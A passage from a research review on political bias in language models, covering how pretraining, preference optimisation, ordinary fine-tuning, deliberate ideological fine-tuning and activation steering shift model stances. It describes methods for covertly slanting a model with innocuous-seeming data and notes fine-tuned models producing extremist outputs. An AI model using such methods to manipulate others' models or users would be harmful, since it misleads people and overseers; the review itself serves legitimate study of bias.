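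They also report that DPO only partly moves a model against its earlier stance, but that doesn't hold for every topic. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90, slightly more than it raised support (0.84) in the reverse condition. PPO also doesn't always preserve the result of SFT. In the Alpaca-trained Llama, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. That figure may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen, and at least one of the two sets must be a mistake.

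### How far the two findings fit together

The studies disagree partly because they begin at different stages of training. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining out, so when they call SFT the dominant influence, they are comparing it only with preference optimisation. A base model could already lean left before SFT makes that lean stronger, weaker or less visible.

A model's stance is also different from its willingness to state it. In a sample of WildChat's neutral items, 62% were refusals or similar evasions and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to refuse more often can keep its political lean in the answers it still gives. Suppose a base model supports immigration in 40% of its answers, opposes it in 20% and is neutral in 40%. After training on refusals, the figures are 14%, 7% and 79%. The probability of a neutral answer has risen by 0.39, but supportive answers still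 outnumber opposing ones by two to one.

A greater willingness to state an existing lean would explain some of these results but not all of them. Under SimPO, the neutral share on climate action fell and support gained nearly all of the difference, which fits this explanation. Under DPO, the neutral share on immigration fell by 0.12 and the share opposed rose by 0.10, so more than willingness probably changed. Reporting support as a share of all non-neutral answers at each saved version would help separate the two effects.

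The two explanations of OLMo 2's lean are especially hard to separate because its pretraining and SFT data both lean left. The final model would lean left whether SFT left the stances from pretraining alone or overwrote them completely. Telling these apart would require fine-tuning the same base model on data with a different lean.

### Topics on which the direction changes

Comparisons of base models with their finished versions show that post-training can affect bias differently depending on the topic. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a way to get yes-or-no answers from most base models, using the Smartvote answers of 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament. Each prompt contained one politician's answers to 60 policy questions, and the model had to predict that politician's answer to a question about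 values. The bias score is the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said yes, in percentage points.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 8B, base → tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| One parent should stay home full-time | +17.7 → −28.9 | +21.0 → −26.5 |
| Digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks | −26.8 → −73.1 | −23.5 → +0.9 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegration | −3.6 → −26.4 | −2.9 → −18.8 |
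| Average size over all seven statements | 12.8 → 28.7 | 9.2 → 9.4 |

In the larger model, instruction tuning left the average size of the bias almost unchanged while moving some topics a long way.

The change of sign on parenting reflects a move from near neutrality to strong disagreement, not a reversal of a conservative position. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the larger base model's score of +21.0 means that it gave "yes" a probability of about 51%. After tuning, the probability was about 3%. On digitalisation, the larger model's score went from negative to practically zero, so the change removed a bias without creating the opposite one.

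The base models also predicted the politicians' answers poorly. The larger Llama's accuracy was 54.5% before tuning and 83.9% after. The base version of OLMo, a predecessor of OLMo 2, answered "no" every time, so its scores can't be compared with the other models' scores as measures of political bias.

Post-training had a clearer effect in a test of bias between countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described conflicts between two countries to seven pairs of base and chat models, then asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with log-odds of −0.15, or about a 46% chance of choosing China. The chat version had log-odds of 2.91, or about a 95% chance. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, though most shifts were much smaller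 than Qwen's.

Bladon and Bent conclude that this bias originates in post-training but acknowledge that base models may have leanings the test doesn't detect. The Qwen base model nearly always chose one of the two permitted letters, so it could handle the format. But it may have understood the conflicts less well than the chat model, and that would also bring its answers close to an even split. A preference between countries could also have a different origin from a stance on taxes or migration.

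### Whether further training removes a learned preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the political content of the fine-tuning data. They took 200 American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and reworded some of them for training. They built 11 datasets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They scored each model by dividing the number of its answers that matched the Democratic majority by the number that matched either party's majority.

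SFT on these datasets gave Llama 3.1 8B scores from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a dataset that was 40% to 60% Democratic could remove the preference, whatever the starting score. DPO kept more of the earlier preference. It left the model close to its starting score when the dataset was balanced, and removed an extreme preference only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party. Some sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers, couldn't restore balance with any of the 11 datasets.

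The order of training also affected how firmly a preference held. Some models favoured Republican answers after two stages of training. Override, an intervention applied while a model answers, changed 2% of answers from those that had favoured Republican answers from the start and 10% from those that had first been neutral. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how persistent their bias is because they were trained differently.

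These datasets consisted entirely of opinion questions, while fewer than 2% of OLMo 2's SFT documents are political. Liu and colleagues also tested removal only on questions that the training data covered with different wording. In a related experiment, preferences changed less on questions that the data didn't cover, so a balanced dataset may not remove a political lean on topics it omits.

The results suggest that a political bias can survive ordinary post-training even if it isn't hard to change. In OLMo 2, the SFT data lean the same way as the pretraining data, and common preference datasets contain few pairs that differ in political stance. Training on such data would therefore do little to move a model towards the other side.

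### Training for truthfulness

Developers also train models to be truthful, which could have political effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during preference optimisation. They used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

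Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and three sizes of a base model called Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher than the right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The left lean was strong on labour unions and clear on renewable energy, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

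Political material in the datasets is an unlikely cause. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and the researchers removed what they found. They also trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones share features of style, such as more negations. Shared style could explain the result for one dataset, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but not for the other three.

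The lean therefore probably depends on both stages, with pretraining supplying the political associations and training on facts bringing them out. But the experiment doesn't show that truthfulness in particular is responsible, because Fulay and colleagues didn't train comparison models for an unrelated goal, such as brevity. They suggest this comparison for later research.

### Is a left lean inevitable?

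Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Harmlessness, as developers define it, means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly progressive concerns. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and the sacred, but developers don't instruct models to promote these. Honesty means following the scientific consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that critics who want to remove the left lean are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

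Hagendorff also holds that the lean enters in post-training and not necessarily through the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues reply that their results point to pretraining. This challenges Hagendorff's account of where the lean comes from, but not the claim that it is inevitable. If training for harmlessness always pushes a model to the left, it will do so whether or not the base model already leans that way.

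The topic results are a more serious problem for the argument, which works better for questions of fact than for questions of value. A model that accepts the evidence on climate change will disagree with people who deny it. But honesty doesn't settle whether taxes should rise, and the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation. Harmlessness doesn't settle abortion either, because the two sides disagree about who is harmed.

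The choice of SFT data also affects the lean, which suggests that the lean isn't inevitable. The same Llama base model became more neutral on immigration after SFT on WildChat and more supportive of it after SFT on Alpaca. Much of that neutrality came from refusals to answer, so it doesn't prove that a helpful model can also be balanced. Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence because it could answer without one-sided arguments in the Washington Post replication, though some of its answers still favoured the left.

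## What fine-tuning for another purpose does to political stances

Fine-tuning a model to write shorter summaries, or to answer in a company's own style, can change the model's stances on taxes or policing, even when the training examples never mention those topics. The company usually checks only whether the model does the task better.

### Shifts after film reviews and mathematics

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon 3) with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which takes less compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters. For each of four tasks, they chose one neutral dataset and one political one.

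| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, centre or right |
| Conversation | General chats | American voters' chats with models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News on political topics |

This produced nine versions of each model, the original and eight fine-tuned ones. The researchers gave each version the PCT with ten different instructions and eight combinations of sampling settings, for 2,880 tests in all. Some fine-tuned models could not answer every statement, and discarding the incomplete tests left 2,693 results.

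A two-way analysis of variance separated the effect of the instruction from that of fine-tuning and tested for an interaction between them. For each of the three, the F value compares the variation with what chance would produce, and a value near 1 or below means no detectable effect. Fine-tuning had a clear effect on both scores in every model except Falcon, whose economic score hardly changed (F = 0.02). The other F values for fine-tuning ranged from 13 to 221.

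Fine-tuning on neutral data shifted the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political data. Across four models, four tasks and two scores, Kamal and colleagues counted significant shifts in 26 of 32 cases with neutral data and 24 of 32 with political data. They conclude that the scores change whatever the content of the data. They argue that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the result casts doubt on the test as a measure of bias in models.

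The sizes of the shifts, in points on the 20-point scale, complicate that conclusion.

| Model, task and score | After neutral data | After political data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, classification, social | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Falcon, conversation, social | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Llama, question answering, economic | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| Mistral, summarisation, economic | 4.28 | 2.36 |

On the social axis, fine-tuning on neutral and political data for the same task led to significantly different scores in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons. Llama's social score moved in opposite directions after fine-tuning on general chats and on political chats. So the content affects the score, but we can't predict how far the score will move just from knowing that a dataset is political.

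Training on mathematics problems most likely changed the economic score by three points because it changed how the model fills in questionnaires, for example by making it choose the first option or the mildest one more often. Kamal and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't reverse the statements or the answer options. One of their own checks also supports this explanation. They repeated part of the experiment with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, in full and in a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. After training on film reviews, the social score moved 4.1 points in one direction in the full model and 3.8 points in the other direction in the compressed one. If the reviews had taught the model anything political, both scores should have moved in the same direction.

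The significance tests also make the results look firmer than they are. The sampling settings had little effect on most scores, so the 80 tests of each version are closer to ten tests repeated eight times. With so much repetition, a shift of only 0.32 points in Falcon counted as significant. A significant shift also need not be a reversal. Moving four points to the right would take a model from −2 to the other side of the scale but leave a model that started at −8 clearly on the left. The two scores alone also can't show whether a shift came from many statements or a few, or whether the stance on any one topic persisted.

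### Defensible data with a consistent slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied data that look harmless but consistently favour one side. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each in three ways. One answer stressed incentives and the costs of government intervention, another stressed market failures and inequality, and the third was a balanced textbook answer. All the answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check.

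The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and then questioned it about other subjects, from criminal justice to holidays. An LLM judge rated each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For every question, they calculated

shift = average rating after fine-tuning − average rating before

so a positive shift is a move to the left. They define breadth as the range of subjects absent from the training data on which the average shift differs reliably from zero. Amplification is the amount by which this shift exceeds the one they get by merely showing the original model a few of the training examples in its prompt.

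They also made datasets closer to what a company might use. Two contained 62 answers to business questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank. Another contained 50 answers on human resources (HR), written in the voice of a consultant who explains workplace problems in structural terms and stresses inclusion.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift | Share of the matching economics shift |
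|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 | – |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 | – |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 | 78% |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 | 73% |
| HR advice | 50 | +0.152 | 90% |

Fine-tuning on either economics set shifted the model's stances on all ten political subjects tested and on most everyday ones, such as shopping habits. Answers to the control questions, which were about hobbies and games, shifted by 0.05 or less. The pattern was nearly the same with three judges from other model families, and in a test that needed no judge because the model chose between two prepared answers.

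The original model averaged about 0.58, a little left of the midpoint. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered the average to about 0.39, and fine-tuning on right-leaning business advice lowered it to about 0.45, so by this measure both reversed the lean. However, whether the original lean persisted depends on the test. On the PCT, the model trained on right-leaning economics moved from −8.4 to −4.0 on the economic axis, which is still well to the left. On the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting advice application, its answers still matched the Greens' most closely.

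The researchers also used two sets of 85 prompts that invite extreme views, most of them leading questions. Models trained on right-leaning data sometimes gave genetic explanations for differences between racial groups, and models trained on left-leaning data became more open to political violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the right-wing prompts after training on right-leaning economics data, and from 0.11 to 0.37 on the left-wing prompts after training on left-leaning economics data. Few users ask such questions, but the outputs matter to a company that has tested its model only on bonds and pricing.

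A real company's records would probably be less uniform than these datasets, in which nearly every answer leans the same way by design. Graham and colleagues also trained on human-written text, taken from explanatory pages by American think tanks. Training on 147 conservative and libertarian examples moved the model by −0.07, and training on 92 progressive ones moved it by +0.11. So the effect doesn't require synthetic text, though these pages were openly political and covered some of the test subjects.

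### Why balanced answers moved the model too

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten political subjects, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues infer that "balanced" economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. Their figures fit the simpler explanation that the model learned to give balanced answers and its existing left lean shrank.

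If so, the shift should be largest where the original lean was largest, and it was. On criminal justice the rating fell from 0.65 to about 0.54, while on cultural taste it fell only from 0.54 to about 0.52. On each of the ten subjects, the rating moved between half and four fifths of the way to the midpoint of 0.5.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B and found smaller shifts in the same directions, −0.04 for the right-leaning economics set and +0.09 for the left-leaning one. The balanced set moved the model by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning set did. This result would be less surprising if the balanced answers teach neutrality to a model that starts at 0.58 than if they contain a weak right-wing slant.

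On the prompts that invite extreme right-wing views, the model trained on balanced economics scored 0.28, the same as the one trained on right-leaning economics. A habit of giving both sides would raise this score, because the judge is instructed to count a "both sides" reply to a bigoted premise as partly going along with it.

The balanced set also helps explain Kamal and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning on it moved GPT-4.1's economic PCT score by 4.9 points, slightly more than the right-leaning set did, but its effect on free text was only about a quarter as large. A model that had learned to hedge therefore looked much like one that had learned right-wing economics on the questionnaire. Several of the large PCT shifts after fine-tuning on neutral data may likewise have come with only small changes in the models' free text.

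### What determines how far a stance moves

The clearest factor is whether the examples share a slant the model can learn. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music, with no political content. One set expressed a preference for country music and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country set moved the model to the right on all ten political subjects, and training on the other set moved it to the left on all ten.

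In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, on about 100 examples that named a favourite sports team. One version favoured teams from the American South and the other favoured teams from coastal states. The two versions shifted in similar ways, with more support for both gun rights and abortion, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative.

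The difference may lie in the examples. The music answers often gave reasons that express values, such as a preference for lyrics that aren't "filthy", whereas a bare team name expresses none. Terry's models may also have become less coherent. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine political questions, while the fine-tuned versions spread their probability across ratings and sometimes contradicted their own ratings when Terry asked for an explanation. They may also have simply learned to express opinions, since every training example expressed one.

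The number of examples seems to matter less, at least between 50 and 200. Fifty HR answers had nearly as much effect as 200 economics answers, and more than the 92 progressive think-tank examples. But these sets also differ in subject and style, and no experiment here varied only the number of examples. More intensive training did increase the effect. Doubling the passes through the left-leaning data from four to eight raised Gemma's shift from 0.073 to 0.087.

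Tone has a less consistent effect. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatty style but kept the arguments, the shift in free text shrank from −0.20 to −0.13, and they concluded that a conversational tone weakens the effect. (These figures come from a repeat of the main test, which gave slightly larger shifts.) On questions with fixed options, however, the chatty version had the stronger effect. It took the economic PCT score to +1.4, compared with −4.0 for the academic version, and made the Free Democrats, a pro-market party, the closest match on the Wahl-O-Mat. Testing only free text would therefore underestimate the change. Perhaps training in the model's usual style preserves its tendency to write balanced replies, which a forced choice bypasses.

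It would be natural to expect stances on subjects close to the training data to move most. That is only partly true:

| Subject of the question | Shift after right-leaning economics |
|---|---|
| Economics questions held back from training | −0.23 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 |
| Environment | −0.25 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 |
| Leisure | −0.05 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 |

Stances on criminal justice moved more than stances on economics itself. A test with American survey questions gives a similar result. Graham and colleagues measured how much closer each model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning economics differed by 0.24 on gun policy and by 0.14 on economic inequality, but not at all on automation, although automation is surely closer to economics than guns are. This may be partly because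 the measure can't vary much on questions where the parties agree. Still, a topic's political associations appear to predict how much stances on it will shift better than its subject matter does. One possible mechanism is a small set of internal units that affect stances on many topics at once, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified in a study of deliberate political training, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*.

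### Previewing the shift and diluting the data

Fine-tuning costs money, so a cheap way to anticipate its effect on political stances would be useful. Graham and colleagues propose few-shot prompting, which means putting a few training examples into the original model's prompt. They used five examples, told the model to continue with the same style and values on all topics, and repeated this with five random selections of examples. They conclude that the method indicates which way fine-tuning will shift the model's stances, although fine-tuning shifts them further.

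This holds for the left-leaning economics set. Averaged over the ten political subjects, the examples in the prompt moved the model by +0.15 and fine-tuning moved it by about +0.20. With the right-leaning set, the examples moved it by only −0.01 and fine-tuning by about −0.20, so nearly the whole effect was amplification. On criminal justice, the examples moved the model slightly to the left, but fine-tuning moved it far to the right.

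A company that relied on the preview would therefore have missed the larger change, which weakens or reverses the model's original lean. The preview did work on economics questions, where the right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21 when placed in the prompt and by −0.26 when used for training. A preview that shows a clear shift on the subject of the training data is probably more reliable than one that shows no shift on other subjects.

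Another possible safeguard is to mix in unrelated data. Graham and colleagues combined each set of 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones on programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The right-leaning set's average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, and only the environment and science remained significantly affected. The left-leaning set's average shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10, and all ten subjects remained affected.

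Graham and colleagues suggest that mixing political data with generic data weakens its effect more when it opposes the model's existing lean. If so, mixing protects a left-leaning model fairly well against becoming right-leaning, but less well against becoming more left-leaning. They trained only one model on each mixture and tried only one ratio, so a larger share of generic data might work better.

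### The same questions before and after training

No published study appears to have tested a model on the same policy statements, with several paraphrases and negations, before and after fine-tuning for an ordinary task. That would be the most direct test of whether a stance survives rewording and fine-tuning together. A few studies with similar designs suggest that fine-tuning can change both a model's stance and how consistently the model expresses it.

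Kamal and colleagues varied the instruction before each statement but kept the statement the same. The effect of fine-tuning clearly depended on the instruction in Gemma and Mistral, but this interaction was not significant in Llama or Falcon. For Gemma and Mistral, a comparison before and after fine-tuning may therefore give different results with different instructions.

Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions 159 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and presented every question with the answers in both orders.

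| Training data | Left answer chosen, listed second | Left answer chosen, listed first | Questions whose majority answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 78% | 18% |
| Right-leaning economics | 23% | 62% | 40% |
| Balanced economics | 61% | 58% | 14% |
| Left-leaning economics | 84% | 87% | 4% |

After training on right-leaning economics, the model mostly chose the right-wing answer when the options were listed in one order and the left-wing answer when they were reversed. It had lost much of its old lean without firmly acquiring a new one. Always listing the right-leaning answer first would have shown a drop of 38 percentage points in left-wing choices, but the average over both orders is 27. Training in the direction of the existing lean made the answers steadier. These results fit the general rule that near-even choices are the easiest to change, but that rule can't be the whole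 explanation, because the model trained on balanced answers was also closer to even than the original, yet changed its answer less often.

Osman and colleagues found that the developer's own instruction tuning doesn't uniformly make a model's stances more consistent across different ways of asking either.

The closest evidence on new wordings concerns personal values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) deliberately trained three models to rate one value lower, using data that left the ratings of other values unchanged. On descriptions the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while the others moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. The change persisted under rewording and stayed fairly narrow. Training examples that keep answers on other topics unchanged may also limit how far a political shift spreads, though nobody has shown this for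 ordinary task data.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examines traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, but its design would also suit political stances. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and compared models before and after fine-tuning on medical advice. A null test compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to show how large a difference can arise by chance. Kaplan also treats the six paraphrases as one question in the analysis, because counting near-copies separately would make the results look more precise than they are.

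In a preliminary run with seven traits, two traits changed but the overall score didn't. Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide a change. With reasoning on, one model's answers barely changed even when three quarters of its training examples contained harmful advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as that share rose. Graham and colleagues tested only models that don't reason before answering, so it is unknown whether reasoning can also hide political shifts. An operator who fine-tunes a reasoning model and later turns reasoning off to save money could see its stances change without further training.

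## Attempts to change or remove political bias by training or steering

Fine-tuning for an ordinary task doesn't push a model's political stances steadily in one direction, so a lean may survive it only because little pushed against it. Deliberate attempts to change a lean are a harder test. Some researchers have trained models to take a side, and others have trained them to treat both sides alike. A third approach alters the model's internal signals while it answers, without further training. Most of these attempts shifted the models' stances, but often less precisely than intended, and they sometimes weakened other abilities.

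### Small political datasets

Political fine-tuning already took few resources in 2024. Zhang and colleagues build on one early demonstration, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* by Chen, He and colleagues (2024). The paper introduced IdeoINST, a set of about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Training on one side's answers changed a model's stances, including on topics it wasn't trained on. For example, a model trained on right-leaning answers about race also changed its stance on the economy.

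In the same year, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, turned social media posts into training data. They took posts for the right from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and posts for the left from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters discarded unsuitable posts. For each remaining post, it wrote a question that the post could answer, then two new answers, one for the target side and one against it. Agiza and colleagues used these pairs of answers to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO.

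The two answers in each *PoliTune* pair differ in stance by design, unlike those in common preference datasets, so training pushes the model consistently in one direction. But the answers can also differ in other ways. One question in the right-leaning set asks how to check the credibility of sources. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one relies on academic journals, fact-checking websites and the BBC. A model trained on this pair may become more right-wing, but it may also become less careful with facts.

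### Costs to other abilities

Two of the three *PoliTune* researchers later examined such side effects in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026). The paper compares Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained on the *PoliTune* data, with seven models that were only instructed to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

Both methods moved the models' PCT scores and their stated opinions of the parties, but the role-playing models tended to be further left than the trained ones, whichever side they were supposed to represent. Role-play instructions therefore left more of the original lean in place than targeted training did.

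Training had a price in reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies.

| Model | Trained left | Original | Trained right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |

The right-trained Mistral scored little better than guessing among four options. Llama's score barely fell when it was trained to the right but fell ten points when it was trained to the left, so neither political direction consistently damages reasoning. Korver and colleagues attribute the damage to the quality of the data. They didn't train a model on non-political posts of similar quality, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from the political content.

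The right-trained Mistral also lost the most accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions, such as where Barack Obama was born. Across all the models, those with more right-wing scores tended to answer fewer politically sensitive questions correctly, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.60. Korver and colleagues call this a trade-off between political alignment and truthfulness. But their scores run from left to right, so the correlations don't show that a stronger lean in either direction makes a model less truthful. The left-trained models did better on these questions than the original models.

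Another drawback of role-playing was a stronger bias in how the model described people. Korver and colleagues had the models complete short descriptions of 40 invented Americans, each labelled once as a liberal and once as a conservative, and compared how positive the completions were on a scale from −10 to 10. GPT-4.1 in its right-wing role favoured conservatives by 3.4 points, while the right-trained Llama favoured them by 1.0 and the right-trained Mistral by 0.5. A model can therefore express a firm political position without describing its opponents much more negatively.

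### Adopting a position or imitating its style

A model trained on conservative text might learn to sound conservative without making conservative choices. One experiment in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, by Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), comes close to testing this distinction directly. They trained Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to represent five American political positions. The data included politicians' statements, which GPT-4o had rewritten as first-person opinions, and sets of five statements to rank by agreement.

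The researchers then asked each model whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. They used the answers to compute an ideology score between 0 (progressive) and 1 (conservative), with a method that places politicians close together if they sponsor the same bills. The table's averages for right-wing and conservative-right politicians are calculated from the published z-scores.

| Position | Politicians | Phi-2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
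|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Left-wing | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Centre | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-wing | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Conservative right | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

No prompt in this condition named an ideology, yet the scores of all three models follow the expected order. A writing style alone shouldn't produce this result, so the training probably changed the models' choices as well as their phrasing. However, the prompts included the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have supported one party's bills without weighing their content. The training prompts also told the model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology". If the test prompts did the same, the trained positions may be weaker in an ordinary chat.

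Neighbouring positions were hard to separate, so moving a model to one side is evidently much easier than placing it at a chosen point. The two left-wing versions of Llama scored 0.26 and 0.28, though the politicians they represent average 0.11 and 0.25. The economic scores on the PCT had the same problem. The progressive left and the centre were 2.4 points apart when Paschalides and colleagues only told the original models which position to take, and 7.4 points apart after training, without that instruction. The gap between the two left-wing positions grew only from 0.7 to 1.0 points and the gap between the two right-wing ones from 0.4 to 1.9, and neither final gap was statistically significant.

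### Neurons that several topics share

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that each produce one number, called an activation, for every token. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the same neurons are involved in stances on different topics. They worked with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained two copies of a model on one IdeoINST topic, one copy on the left-leaning answers and the other on the right-leaning answers.
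2. They ran the same questions and answers through both copies and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer.
3. For each neuron they computed a difference score, d = √(average of (right activation − left activation)²), and kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. They repeated this for all six topics. Neurons on all six lists are "general political neurons", and the others on a topic's list are "topic-specific".

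Comparing two trained copies of a model isolates political differences better than comparing one model before and after training. Both copies have learned the format and length of the training answers, so most of the remaining differences between them should be political.

General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so 87% of the neurons on a typical topic's list were on the lists for all six topics. Some of this overlap may be unrelated to politics, because the score doesn't adjust for how strongly a neuron usually responds, so neurons with large activations are more likely to appear on every list. The "topic-specific" label is also too narrow, since such a neuron can appear on up to five of the six lists.

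Zhang and colleagues tested what the neurons do by copying activations from a model trained to lean right into the original model as it generated text. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the original model's stances to the right on all topics, while copying those of neurons specific to one topic mainly moved its stance on that topic.

Next they trained the models on right-leaning answers again, but kept the general neurons fixed. They measured the spread as the typical change in stance on the five topics outside the training data (the root mean square), on a scale where −1 is left and 1 is right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

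| Training topic | Ordinary training | General neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which appears to refer to the drop of 0.2 on the scale. The reduction is a third of the original spread in this model and between a third and two fifths across the four models. The stance on the training topic still moved about as far as before.

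Most of the spread remained, so it can't depend only on the general neurons. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they raised the cut-off from 5% to 25%. They fixed all the same neurons and many more, but the average spread rose back to 0.58, apparently because training produced the same change in other ways.

The measurement also has no neutral option. The prompt asks the model to write from a political perspective, and GPT-4o-mini then labels the answer left or right. The experiment therefore shows which side a model takes when it must take one, but it would not detect a change towards balanced answers.

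Shared neurons would help explain why fine-tuning on economics moved GPT-4.1's stance on criminal justice. They probably arise because people who write in favour of one left-wing policy often favour others, so a model can predict text more efficiently by representing these positions together. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that models have separate biases and no consistent worldview, because stances can move together from different starting points. For example, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.78 on race and −0.23 on crime. If training moved both stances 0.5 to the right, they would end on opposite sides of zero, at −0.28 and +0.27.

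### Steering a model while it answers

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, changed the stances of Llama 3.1 8B without training the model. They intervened on its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell liberal texts from conservative ones, using 1,280 English examples of each. The best classifier was 90% accurate. They selected the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers, a quarter of the total.

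For each selected head, they averaged its output over the liberal texts and over the conservative texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction v from one side to the other. While the model answered, they changed the head's output:

new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. In the main experiment α was 25, which moves each head's output by 25 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

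In English, this steering moved the PCT scores towards the intended side under all 11 versions of the instruction. The directions came from English texts, but they also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model therefore seems to represent political sides partly in the same way in all five languages. However, steering left many of the test's 62 statements without a usable answer, and the table shows the average number.

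| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

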